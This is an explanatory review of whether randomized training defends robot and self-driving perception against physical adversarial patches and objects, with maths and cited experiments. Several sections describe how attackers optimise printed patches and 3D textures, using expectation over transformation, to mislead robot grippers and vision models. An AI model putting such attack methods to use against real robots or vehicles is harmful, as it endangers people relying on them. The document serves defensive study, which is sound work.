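# Whether domain randomization and augmentation protect robots and self-driving cars against physical adversarial attacks

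## What randomized training does, and how a physical attack differs

Domain randomization trains a robot in a simulator that randomly varies properties of the scene or the robot before each practice run, such as the texture of the table, the colour of the light, the position of the camera or the friction of the gripper. Data augmentation randomly changes recorded images or sensor readings by altering colours, cropping, adding noise, masking out a rectangle or inserting an object. Augmentation that changes only brightness, colour, blur or noise is called photometric augmentation. Developers of robots and self-driving cars use these methods because a model trained on too narrow a range of conditions tends to fail when real conditions differ slightly from those in training.

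In a physical adversarial attack, the attacker computes a pattern or shape that makes the model fail, prints or builds it, and places it where the robot's camera or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) will detect it. Researchers developed domain randomization mainly to address the gap between simulation and reality, rather than to stop attackers. Many robot builders already use it, so it would be convenient if it also protected against these attacks.

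### One arm, many tables

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a red cube. A neural network, called the policy, turns camera images into motor commands. In a simulator without randomization, the table is always the same grey, and the lamp and camera are always in the same place. The network can score well by relying on these fixed details. For instance, it may locate the cube by the contrast between its red and that grey, which fails on a wooden table.

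With randomization, one run has a wooden table, dim bluish light, a camera slightly to the left and a grainy image. The next has brushed metal, yellow light, a higher camera and less grain. The designer sets the ranges, and the simulator draws values from them, usually once at the start of a run, and keeps them fixed until it ends. Over many runs, tricks that work on only one table fail, so the network has to rely on what stays constant, such as the shape of the cube. In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) liken this to regularization, which covers measures that keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

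The variety doesn't have to be realistic. Muratore and colleagues report that vision researchers often cover simulated objects in Perlin noise, a computer-generated pattern not found on real objects, and that this made object detectors more robust. That is encouraging for defending against strange printed patterns, but the noise was random, not designed to fool a detector.

### The average and the worst case

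In symbols, a designer who uses domain randomization looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big],\qquad J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and $\xi$ for the list of randomized properties (texture, light, noise level, camera pose), which the simulator draws from the fixed distribution $p(\xi)$. One run, $\tau$, lasts $T$ time steps. At step $t$ the robot is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r$. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The expected return, $J(\theta,\xi)$, is how well the policy does in one kind of scene, and the outer average runs over all the scenes the designer allowed.

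Adversarial training means training on perturbations that someone (or some program) has optimised against the model. It puts a minimum where the outer average was:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; J(\theta,\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations available to the attacker, and $J(\theta,\delta)$ is the expected return under $\delta$. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) write the same objective in terms of cost, with the maximum and minimum exchanged. In practice, the trainer searches for a $\delta$ that lowers the current policy's return, trains the policy on it, and then has to search again, because the old $\delta$ may no longer be the worst.

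The distribution $p(\xi)$, by contrast, stays the same whatever the policy learns. Even if $\Delta$ and the range of $p(\xi)$ held the same scenes, the two objectives would reward different policies, since a policy can do well on average and terribly in a few scenes. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found a version of this problem when they trained a simulated runner called Half Cheetah under random masses and friction values and tested it on the same ranges. It scored 3,864 on average, against 5,659 for a policy trained with no variation. It had become good at low friction but lost a lot of performance elsewhere. A better choice of friction range fixed the problem, and on another simulated robot, the Hopper, randomization more than doubled the score. Averaging often works, then, but *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement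 Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that an average is a poor goal in safety-critical work, because the situation that matters may carry almost no weight in it.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Muratore and colleagues classify adversarial disturbances as a branch of domain randomization, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes domain randomization as an adversarial choice of mass or friction. Even when an abstract says "randomized", one therefore has to check whether the perturbations were optimised.

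### Where the hope comes from

Randomized training should partly weaken a hostile pattern if the pattern exploits surface features and the training makes the network rely less on them.

In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the second premise most clearly. They passed training images through a small random filter and redrew its weights at every iteration, which changed colours and textures but kept the content the same. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The plain classifier got 40.3% right, which is below chance, presumably because it had learned to rely on brightness. Colour jitter, an ordinary photometric augmentation, raised accuracy to 43.5%, and cutout, which blanks out part of the image, raised it to 41.2%. The random filter raised it to 84.4%. Randomization can therefore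 stop a model from relying on a misleading cue, but which cue depends a good deal on the kind of randomization.

Lee and colleagues also expected training on randomly perturbed inputs to help against adversarial attacks, and it did help against FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), the simplest attack of its family. FGSM changes pixels all over the image in a single computed step, which is quite different from how a printed sticker works.

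The best-known case for randomization is OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a Rubik's cube using only simulated data. The training program automatically widened the ranges of the randomized properties. For the control policy, each property started at a single measured value. The program periodically set one property to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It moved the edge outwards if the average result was above an upper threshold, and back in if the result was below a lower one. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

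Randomization made the robot hand's vision system much more accurate on real images. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With hand-set randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The best control policy was tested on the real robot in ten trials, with sensors inside the cube measuring how far each face had turned. It completed at least half of a full scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. When cameras had to measure the face rotations as well, those success rates fell to 20% and zero.

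The team then put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped fingers together, threw a blanket over the hand and cube, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had trained on none of this, yet it still managed several face rotations and flips under every condition. Akkaya and colleagues did not quantify these trials, but they did measure the effect of a comparable disturbance in simulation. When they disabled a random joint partway through a run, failures jumped and then declined again as the policy, which has a memory, adjusted to the damage.

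The policy's robustness to these surprises is impressive, but people chose the glove and the giraffe by hand. Nobody searched through thousands of possible pokes for the one that would make the policy drop the cube. Even the part of training that the team called "adversarial" used random networks instead of a trained opponent.

*A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, 2025) shows more clearly what randomizing each factor achieves. Wang trained simulated arms on six tasks, such as stacking and assembly, varying one factor at a time: camera pose (100 poses), light colour, tabletop texture (17 textures) or table height. Wang then tested each policy under every kind of variation. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

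| Varied in the test | Trained without these variations | Trained on camera poses | Trained on light | Trained on textures | Trained on table heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Light | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Tabletop texture | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Table height | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Each kind of training helps a great deal with its own factor but does poorly on the others. Of the twelve results on other factors, five are better than the baseline policy's, none by more than 0.07, and seven are worse. Training on camera poses halved success under changed light. Wang concludes that the factors reinforce one another, but these results hardly support that. On a real low-cost arm, a policy trained with several factors randomized together grasped a cube at a rate of 0.44, against 0.28 without randomization,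 but Wang does not report the number of attempts.

None of these tests involved an attacker. But if training on randomized textures does not carry over to a different lamp, it would be a little surprising if it carried over to a pattern computed to cause failure.

### Patches, objects and what the attacker controls

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a model fail. An adversarial object is the three-dimensional version, with an optimised shape or surface. To make a patch, an attacker typically starts with an arbitrary pattern and pastes it into images of the scene. The attacker then computes how a small change to each of the pattern's pixels would affect the model's error, changes the pixels to increase that error, and repeats this many times before printing the result. Schott and colleagues mention patches on road signs as a threat to self-driving cars.

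Much of the theory of adversarial examples concerns a different attacker, one with access to the digital image. The standard formulation takes an image $x$ and allows any altered image $x'$ within a small distance of it, $\lVert x-x'\rVert_p\le\epsilon$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ is some measure of the size of a change and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Every pixel may move, and none may move far. For a patch one can write instead

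$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot q,$$

where $q$ is the patch as it appears in the image, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker has no say over anything outside the mask. Inside it, there is no $\epsilon$: the pattern can be as loud as the printer allows.

A physical attacker also has to choose the pattern in advance. Once the sticker is on the table, the robot moves and the light changes, so the same print appears larger, smaller, tilted or in shadow. Attackers deal with this by optimising the pattern for its average effect over many random views, a technique called expectation over transformation. This is similar to domain randomization, except that it trains the patch instead of the model.

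A patch also changes only what the camera records. The cube weighs what it weighed before and the table is no more slippery. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* draws this line between threats to the observations and changes in the underlying physics, and it matters for reading claims about "randomized training" in general. A policy that has practised under random friction and random mass has had no practice with misleading images. For patches, the relevant randomization is in textures, lighting, camera pose, image noise and stray objects. (Walking robots face a physical adversary of the other sort, one that pushes.)

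### What a fair test needs

An experiment testing whether randomized training protects against such an attack needs to match training budgets, include a random control, use an adaptive attack and measure clean performance.

Models should be compared on equal training budgets, because a defended model can score higher just from training longer. The best policy for OpenAI's robot hand averaged 26.8 successful moves on the Rubik's cube, against 1.8 for a policy with hand-set random ranges, but it had trained for months at a larger scale. Two policies with the same two weeks of training and the same computing power averaged 3.8 and 1.8 moves, and neither got through half a scramble in any of its ten trials. On the easier task of turning a plain block, two policies with matched training differed clearly, with 13.3 and 2.7 successes out of a possible 50. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total number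 of simulated steps equal across all their variants, so longer training can't explain the differences between them.

A random control is a patch or object of the same size and in the same place as the adversarial one, but not optimised. It is needed because any sticker can reduce performance by covering part of the scene or by being unfamiliar to a model trained without stickers. Suppose an arm succeeds in 90% of trials on a bare table, 60% with a random sticker and 55% with an optimised one. Most of the damage then comes from clutter, and training on random clutter might well repair it. If the figures were 90%, 88% and 10%, the optimisation would cause nearly all the damage. Without the control, the two cases would look much alike. The glove and giraffe tests were, in effect, random controls without an attack for comparison.

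In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack against the defended model. A patch computed for the old model may fail on the new one merely because the weights have changed, so its failure is little evidence that a newly optimised patch would fail too. Testing on a patch held out of training has the same problem, unless the attacker made that patch against the defended model. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained robot policies against a second network that added disturbances to the motor commands. A policy trained against one such adversary scored well against it and very badly against adversaries from other training runs, although these had no more power than the first. Policies trained against three adversaries at once did much better.

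Clean performance is how well the system does with no attack present. It should be reported with every attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended failure), because a defence can make a system more robust but worse at its task. Schott and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the adversary is allowed too large a set of perturbations, and training drifts towards a policy that picks every action with equal probability. A patch cannot change how that policy chooses actions, but a robot using it will not pick up the cube.

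## Why random variation can miss the worst case

Training on random patches prepares a model for their typical effects. An optimised patch can have a much larger effect, and the gap grows with the number of pixels the attacker controls. A model that outputs a single score illustrates why.

### A patch of 2,500 pixels

Suppose a robot reaches for the cube only when a score is above some threshold, and the score depends on a patch of 50 by 50 pixels:

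$$s = s_0+\sum_{i=1}^{2500} w_i\,\delta_i .$$

Here $s_0$ is the score with a plain grey patch, $\delta_i$ is how far pixel $i$ moves from grey, and $w_i$ is that pixel's weight, which is either 0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel can move from grey by up to 0.5 in either direction, as far as black or white.

An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers it by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so changing all 2,500 pixels lowers it by 12.5.

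If each pixel is instead made black or white by a coin toss, about half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of $n$ independent steps of size $a$, each up or down at random, has a standard deviation of $a\sqrt{n}$, so a random patch typically shifts the score by about $0.005 \times \sqrt{2{,}500} = 0.25$. The optimised patch shifts it 50 times as far, because the total of aligned contributions grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical total of random ones grows only with its square root.

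Few random patches do much better than the typical one. To produce a shift of 2.5, a fifth of the optimum, a random patch must match the attacker's choice of sign at 60% of its pixels, or 1,500 of 2,500. The number of matches in a random patch averages 1,250 with a standard deviation of 25, so 1,500 is ten standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. A simulator that drew a billion patches a second would take several million years, on average, to produce one.

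This matters for training because the model learns from the examples it is given. Suppose the score with a grey patch is 1 above the threshold. A coin-toss patch pushes it below the threshold about once in 30,000 draws, so training on such patches produces almost no failures, and the model looks robust. An attacker needs to lower the score by only 1 out of a possible 12.5, and can do so by changing every pixel by a barely visible 0.04.

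### From one score to a deep network

The example leaves out several complications. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on other pixels and the rest of the scene, so the "weights" differ from frame to frame. An attacker who needs one print to work in many frames therefore can't align it perfectly with all of them. In real textures such as stripes or wood grain, neighbouring pixels vary together, which may shift the output much further than pixel noise if the network is sensitive to such patterns. Cameras and printers blur fine detail. A robot acts many times in a run, so one wrong action may lead to larger errors or may do no harm. Training also changes the weights, which the example held fixed.

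The square-root relationship still holds under at least the first of these complications, for any classifier whose decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the label changes) is smooth and nearly flat around the image in question. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change that flips a classifier's label with the change needed in a randomly chosen direction. If the smallest change has length $r^*$ and the input has $d$ dimensions (one for each pixel value), the random change has to be about $\sqrt{d}\,r^*$ long. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already distinguished robustness to the smallest label-flipping change from robustness to random changes for linear and quadratic classifiers.

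It also covers attackers with limited control. Suppose the attacker may optimise, but only within $m$ randomly chosen directions. The required change is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^*.$$

With control over 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the smallest one that alters the label. Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four pairings of a network with a set of images, using 1,000 images for each. The measured lengths were on average within 10% of the formula, even when $m$ was a hundredth of $d$. For the networks that took large photographs, $\sqrt{d}$ was about 400, so random noise had to be plainly visible before it changed the label. They also built a change entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered photograph looked the same as before, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

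A patch also limits the attacker to part of the input. A 50 by 50 patch covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common size. If the patch behaved like a random set of directions, the attacker would need a change about 4.5 times as large as the smallest one that would work across the whole image. It doesn't quite behave that way, since its pixels are adjacent and may cover something the network ignores. But the attacker can change those pixels as much as the printer allows, so a change 4.5 times as large looks achievable.

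The linear example limits each pixel separately instead of limiting the total length of the change. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out that case too. Up to a constant factor, the ratio between the random noise and the optimised change needed to flip the label is

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_2}=\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} .$$

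With 2,500 weights, the ratio is 50 if they are all equal and about 40 if they point in a random direction. If the classifier relies on only one pixel, the ratio is 1, and random noise is as dangerous as an attack.

### The argument that noise and attacks are linked

Random augmentation may still help against attackers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a model's adversarial examples and its errors under random noise belong to the same region of inputs that the model gets wrong. An attack finds the point in that region nearest the original input, while random noise lands in the region only occasionally.

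For a linear model the link is exact. Take an image, add Gaussian noise (independent bell-curve noise on each pixel value) with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance to the nearest error is then

$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with 3,072 values per image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. So an error rate of 1% on changes of length 5.54 implies an error more than 20 times closer.

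Neural networks fell close to this line, and a theorem from geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, rules out doing much better. For a given error rate in noise, no shape of the error region keeps a typical noisy image further from an error than the flat boundary does. Ford and colleagues conclude that moving errors far away requires making errors in noise extremely rare.

The formula implies that moving the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level requires the model to fail on only about 3 in 10 million noisy copies. Moving it to 1 requires a failure rate of about $10^{-23}$, which corresponds to ten standard deviations, as in the patch example. Researchers could not measure so low a rate in any training run, let alone train on the failures. Training with stronger noise could also move the nearest error farther away, but the models trained this way did poorly on new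 images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, whereas an ordinary network gets 95% of clean test images right.

In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, noise training still improved robustness to small optimised changes, though less than adversarial training did. Adversarial training in turn reduced errors under noise, with exceptions such as a model for handwritten digits that withstood small attacks better but did no better in noise. The gains from noise training were also rather narrow. A network trained with Gaussian noise on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, got 57% of images right under the heaviest test noise, but 10% when the same kind of noisy images were saved as JPEG files. Noise training raised average accuracy over many corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered accuracy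 in fog from 60% to 54%.

Ford and colleagues are right that noise training should push the boundary outwards, for both random and optimised changes, but this doesn't alter the ratio between the two, which is what the result of Fawzi and colleagues describes. Halving every weight in the linear example means that a random patch shifts the score by 0.125 and an optimised one by 6.25, still 50 times as much. Augmentation with noise may therefore give some protection, but far less than performance on random noise suggests. The noise test is more useful as a quick warning that a defence is weak. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences, which other researchers had already broken, gave no improvement in Gaussian noise either.

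All of this concerns small changes spread over the whole image. It is at best suggestive for robots, because randomizing lamps and table textures differs from adding Gaussian noise, and a sticker makes a large change to one part of the image. Schott and colleagues judge that training agents with noisy rewards or noisy actions suits smooth uncertainties in the environment but usually does not prepare them for specific attacks.

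### When random sampling could be enough

The square root also means that the optimum is close to what chance produces when the attacker has few independent choices. The table repeats the coin-toss calculation for smaller numbers of choices, all with equal influence on the score.

| Independent choices | Optimised shift divided by typical random shift | Chance that one random draw reaches a fifth of the optimum |
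|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 25 | 5 | 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 400 | 20 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 2,500 | 50 | about 1 in 10²³ |

With four two-way choices, one random draw in 16 is the attacker's optimum. With 20, it is about one in a million, which a large simulation can still reach. Somewhere in the hundreds of choices, random training stops encountering anything like the attack. The exact point depends on how close to the optimum the attacker must get, which varies by model.

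How far random variation falls short of the worst case depends on the number of choices that affect the output, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. For example, a network that averages over large areas reacts only to the broad colours of a sticker. The gap also depends on how the random patterns are distributed. Franceschi and colleagues show that noise with correlated pixels can close much of it if the noise varies mostly in the directions to which the classifier is sensitive. A designer who knew those directions could randomize along them, but designers usually don't know them, and finding them is most of the work of building an attack.

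Physical constraints can also limit the attacker's options. An object has to hold together, stay in place and keep working from several angles, which rules out most of the fine-grained patterns a digital attack could use. An object on a car roof that hides the car from a lidar detector is a plausible example, since the attacker mainly chooses its shape.

Random training may also be enough when an attack works mainly because its object is unfamiliar, which a random control can reveal. Suppose any sticker in the linear example lowers the score by 3, whatever its pattern. Every random sticker in training then causes this drop, so the model can learn to cancel it.

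(Some defences use randomness when the model runs instead of when it trains, by taking a vote over many noisy or partly masked copies of an image. They work differently, and the section on image classifiers covers them.)

### Searching the simulator for hard cases

Rather than wait for a bad case to turn up, a trainer can look for one. Adversarial domain randomization keeps the simulator's randomized properties but lets an opponent choose their values:

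$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J(\theta,\xi).$$

Here $J(\theta,\xi)$ is again the expected return, and the set $\Xi$ contains every combination of properties within the designer's ranges. As in adversarial training, the program alternates between searching for bad cases and training on them.

Searching for the worst case can help a lot even when only a few properties vary. If a robot fails only when each of ten properties is in the worst tenth of its range, independent, uniform random draws will produce that combination on average once in ten billion runs. A search may find it quickly, provided the robot's performance worsens gradually as the properties approach that combination, so that the search can follow the decline.

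Muratore and colleagues use the name more broadly, and most of the methods they review under it do not change the simulator's properties. For example, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained a second agent to push on fixed points of the robot's body. Mandlekar and colleagues (2017) computed which change to the robot's state would most affect its return and applied such changes at random moments. On four simulated tasks, their agents performed slightly better in new physical settings than agents trained with ordinary randomization. Muratore and colleagues mention an opponent that controls the simulator's properties only as a possible adaptation of an existing two-player method.

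However well the search works, it can only return something that $\Xi$ contains. If the properties are lamp colour, camera height and a choice among 17 table textures, the search returns the worst combination of those three, and no combination can produce a computed pattern on the table. To include patches, the designer has to add the patch itself to the list of properties, which in the earlier example means 2,500 new numbers. The method then becomes adversarial training on patches, and the original randomization contributes little to it. The search can also fail within its own ranges, as when Vinitsky and colleagues' robots learned to beat one trained opponent but lost to others of equal power.

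### Retraining on noise and on attacks

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, ran an early direct comparison of training with random noise and training with optimised perturbations. Their agent played Pong from greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels. They first trained it on clean frames until it played optimally, then continued training with either random noise or fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbations added to every frame.

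Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, but its play degraded severely once the maximum reached 0.05. FGSM was effective at 0.001, about 50 times smaller. Theory predicts a ratio of about the square root of the number of pixels, which is 42 for the 1,764 pixels here. The match is partly luck, because the noise only brightened pixels, but the gap is about the size predicted. Computing a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one each time. This suggests that printed patterns could be effective even though they cannot change from frame to frame.

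Kos and Song then retrained the agent on frames with either random noise (up to 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM perturbations (0.001 or 0.005). They attacked the retrained agent with FGSM at strengths from 0.001 to 0.01. Both kinds of retraining made it more resilient, given enough noise. Retraining on FGSM perturbations may have worked better, and it also helped against attacks stronger and weaker than those used in training.

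So random noise did help against an optimised attack, as Ford and colleagues would expect, but the evidence is limited. Kos and Song call their results preliminary and show them only as curves for a single game. They did not retrain an agent for equally long on clean frames, so extra practice could explain part of the gain. FGSM is also a weak attack, and they warn that slower methods based on full optimisation may still succeed. When they mapped the agent's choices around one frame, retraining of either kind seemed to leave the map more fragmented, with small changes to the frame still changing the action. The improvement Lee and colleagues found with random filters is similarly limited, because they measured it against FGSM at a strength of 0.01 and in the same environments where the agents had trained.

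### Robust to attacks, fragile in other ways

Robustness is not a single quantity, so training against the worst case does not always protect a network from milder, natural changes. Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network did poorly with fog and changes of contrast. Under the strongest change of contrast, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

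*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports the same problem in agents that play Atari games. Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods that penalise an agent during training if a small change to the screen could make it prefer a different action. Korkmaz then changed the brightness, blurred the screen, or rotated or shifted it slightly, without using any knowledge of the agent. Over a range of moderate brightness changes, an adversarially trained agent lost almost all of its performance, while the ordinary agent was barely affected. Korkmaz's explanation is that optimised perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, so training against them did not protect the agent from brightness changes, which alter the broad, slowly varying part of the image.

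How much an image change hurts an agent depends heavily on the training method and the kind of change, so Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training gives more robust agents is too strong for the data. In a comparison at fixed settings on two games, nearly every change severely lowered the scores of nearly every agent, ordinary or not. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent lost about 98% of its score when the screen was shifted by one pixel in each direction. It also lost 98% when the screen was blurred, but the SA-DDQN agent lost only 0.3% under blur.

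*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in networks trained to steer a simulated car using recordings from summer and winter. Most of the normally trained networks drove all 200 test runs in those seasons without leaving the road. Adversarial training with a large perturbation budget made every network unsafe even in those seasons, and it significantly hurt performance in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training data. Normal training did best across the four conditions.

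Adversarial training doesn't reduce every network's accuracy. On a separate task, recognising hand gestures that control a robot, Lechner and colleagues found that adversarial training at a moderate budget reduced one standard network's accuracy on new images from 93.5% to 68.6%. With a much larger network and a more elaborate form of adversarial training, accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 85.9% for the same network trained normally, and accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. A small network with ordinary training had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 94.1%, but almost no resistance to the attack.

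## How attackers make patches survive changes of view and light

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which lets a fixed pattern keep working as the view and the light change. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(A(q,t)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is the pattern, and $t$ is a combination of rotation, scale, position and lighting drawn from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. $A(q,t)$ is the image the camera would record under those conditions, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the correct output. The loss $L$ increases as the model's output gets further from $y$.

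In each step, a program draws a new batch of random views, renders the current pattern in all of them, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average loss. Over many steps, effects that depend on one view cancel out, and effects common to most views build up.

Attackers often randomize the same conditions that designers vary when preparing a robot for the real world. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues varied orientation, distance, background colour, brightness (from half to double), colour balance and camera noise. So if a defender trains with random lighting and camera positions, the attacker has often already designed the attack to work on average across them.

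### What averaging costs the attacker

A pattern that has to work in many views has less effect in each one than a pattern made for that view alone. In the earlier example of a patch with 2,500 pixels, suppose each pixel's weight changes sign from view to view but has its more common sign in 60% of views. An attacker who sets every pixel according to its more common sign matches about 60% of the weights in a typical view. The score then falls by about 12.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2.5, instead of the 12.5 it would fall if every pixel matched. The drop would be about zero if the signs were evenly split, but with a 60% majority it is still ten times the typical effect of a random patch and more than enough to overcome a margin of 1.

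Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the pattern. They also note that no pattern can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, but a robot could not use a camera that did this.

Much of the effect survived under realistic conditions. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle and a baseball with textures optimised to make a standard image classifier label them "rifle" and "espresso", then photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16% and got it right in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier always recognised prints with ordinary textures. No print had a random texture to test whether any unfamiliar texture would cause errors, but unfamiliarity alone would be unlikely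 to make the classifier label a turtle a rifle in particular.

Yuan and Zhang (2026) show in *AdvScene* that the attacker has to randomize the right properties. They inserted patches into 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moved a virtual camera around them. Patches optimized without random views had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Randomizing position, scale and perspective during optimization made patches work over a much wider region, though beyond a certain point larger changes brought no consistent gain. Randomizing only blur, noise and compression left the success rate near zero in most views. As with Wang's robot policies, training with one kind of variation added little robustness to another.

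### Objects for a camera that moves

Flat patches work less well against a robot with a camera on its wrist. As the arm moves, the camera may lose sight of the patch or view it from the side, where it looks like a thin, distorted strip. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore wrapped the pattern around a three-dimensional object. They placed a mustard bottle near a simulated gripper that had learned to reach for a can of tomato soup, and optimised the bottle's surface to draw the gripper towards it. This also kept the bottle in the camera's view.

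For comparison, they optimised a flat patch (the top of a thin slab) in the same way. The table gives the share of runs in which the gripper went to the attacker's object at selected viewing angles. At small angles, the camera faces the flat patch.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch | 3D object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73% | 78% |
| 20–30° | 55% | 62% |
| 40–50° | 31% | 60% |
| 60–70° | 15% | 40% |
| 70–90° | 11% | 34% |

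The 3D object lost strength at steep angles too, but much more slowly.

Distance is another problem because the camera records only broad areas of colour from far away but also picks up fine detail up close. Optimising a texture for all distances at once therefore creates conflicting demands. Lee, Yoon and colleagues started with distant views, which settled the broad pattern, and gradually moved to closer ones, which added the detail. The resulting bottle attracted the gripper in 80% of runs, compared with 74% when they mixed all distances from the start. Going from near to far gave the lowest rate, 67%, because the later work on the broad pattern blurred the detail.

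They report no runs with a random texture, but one of their comparisons partly makes up for this. When they optimised the bottle's texture to disturb the policy but not to attract the gripper, the robot missed the can in 15% of runs, against 82% with the attracting texture. The bottle's odd colouring alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the misses.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and tested them on a real Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination. They had used domain randomization to build the attack, randomizing the lighting while optimizing the textures to prepare them for real conditions. The objects drew the gripper in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. In steady dim or bright light, the rate was between 47% and 57%. Changing light from a monitor reduced it to 37% in one setting and 33% in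 the other, though the robot still missed its real target in half of those trials.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares optimised textures with random controls on objects handled by vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. On one set of simulated tasks, the VLA model OpenVLA failed 16% of the time with ordinary objects, 19% to 24% with recoloured ones, 25% with random noise on the surface and 96% with the optimised texture. The model coped fairly well with random changes to an object's appearance, but this gave it almost no protection against the optimised texture.

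Chen and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with 100 trials per task. Flat patches made it fail in 41% to 51% of trials, flat patches optimised with EOT in 50% to 57%, and 3D textures in about 67%. Averaging over views made flat patches more effective, but switching to a 3D texture raised the failure rate more.

### Attacking a policy the attacker has never seen

In the main experiments so far, the attacker could compute how the victim would respond to each change. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses randomization instead of this knowledge. Pan and colleagues trained a collection of stand-in victims for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The stand-ins differed in their physics (21 versions), rewards, available actions, learning algorithms and network structures.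 The researchers then trained an attacking network to make small changes to the stand-ins' observations that lowered their average reward. They tested this network on a victim trained under conditions not used for the stand-ins.

The randomized attacker did more damage than one trained against a single stand-in when the victim's physics, network or available actions were unknown. It sometimes did better than attacks with full access to the victim. It was less effective when the victim's reward was unknown, probably because a different reward makes it a different task. Training against varied stand-ins therefore helps an attack work on new victims, much as varied training helps a robot work on unfamiliar floors.

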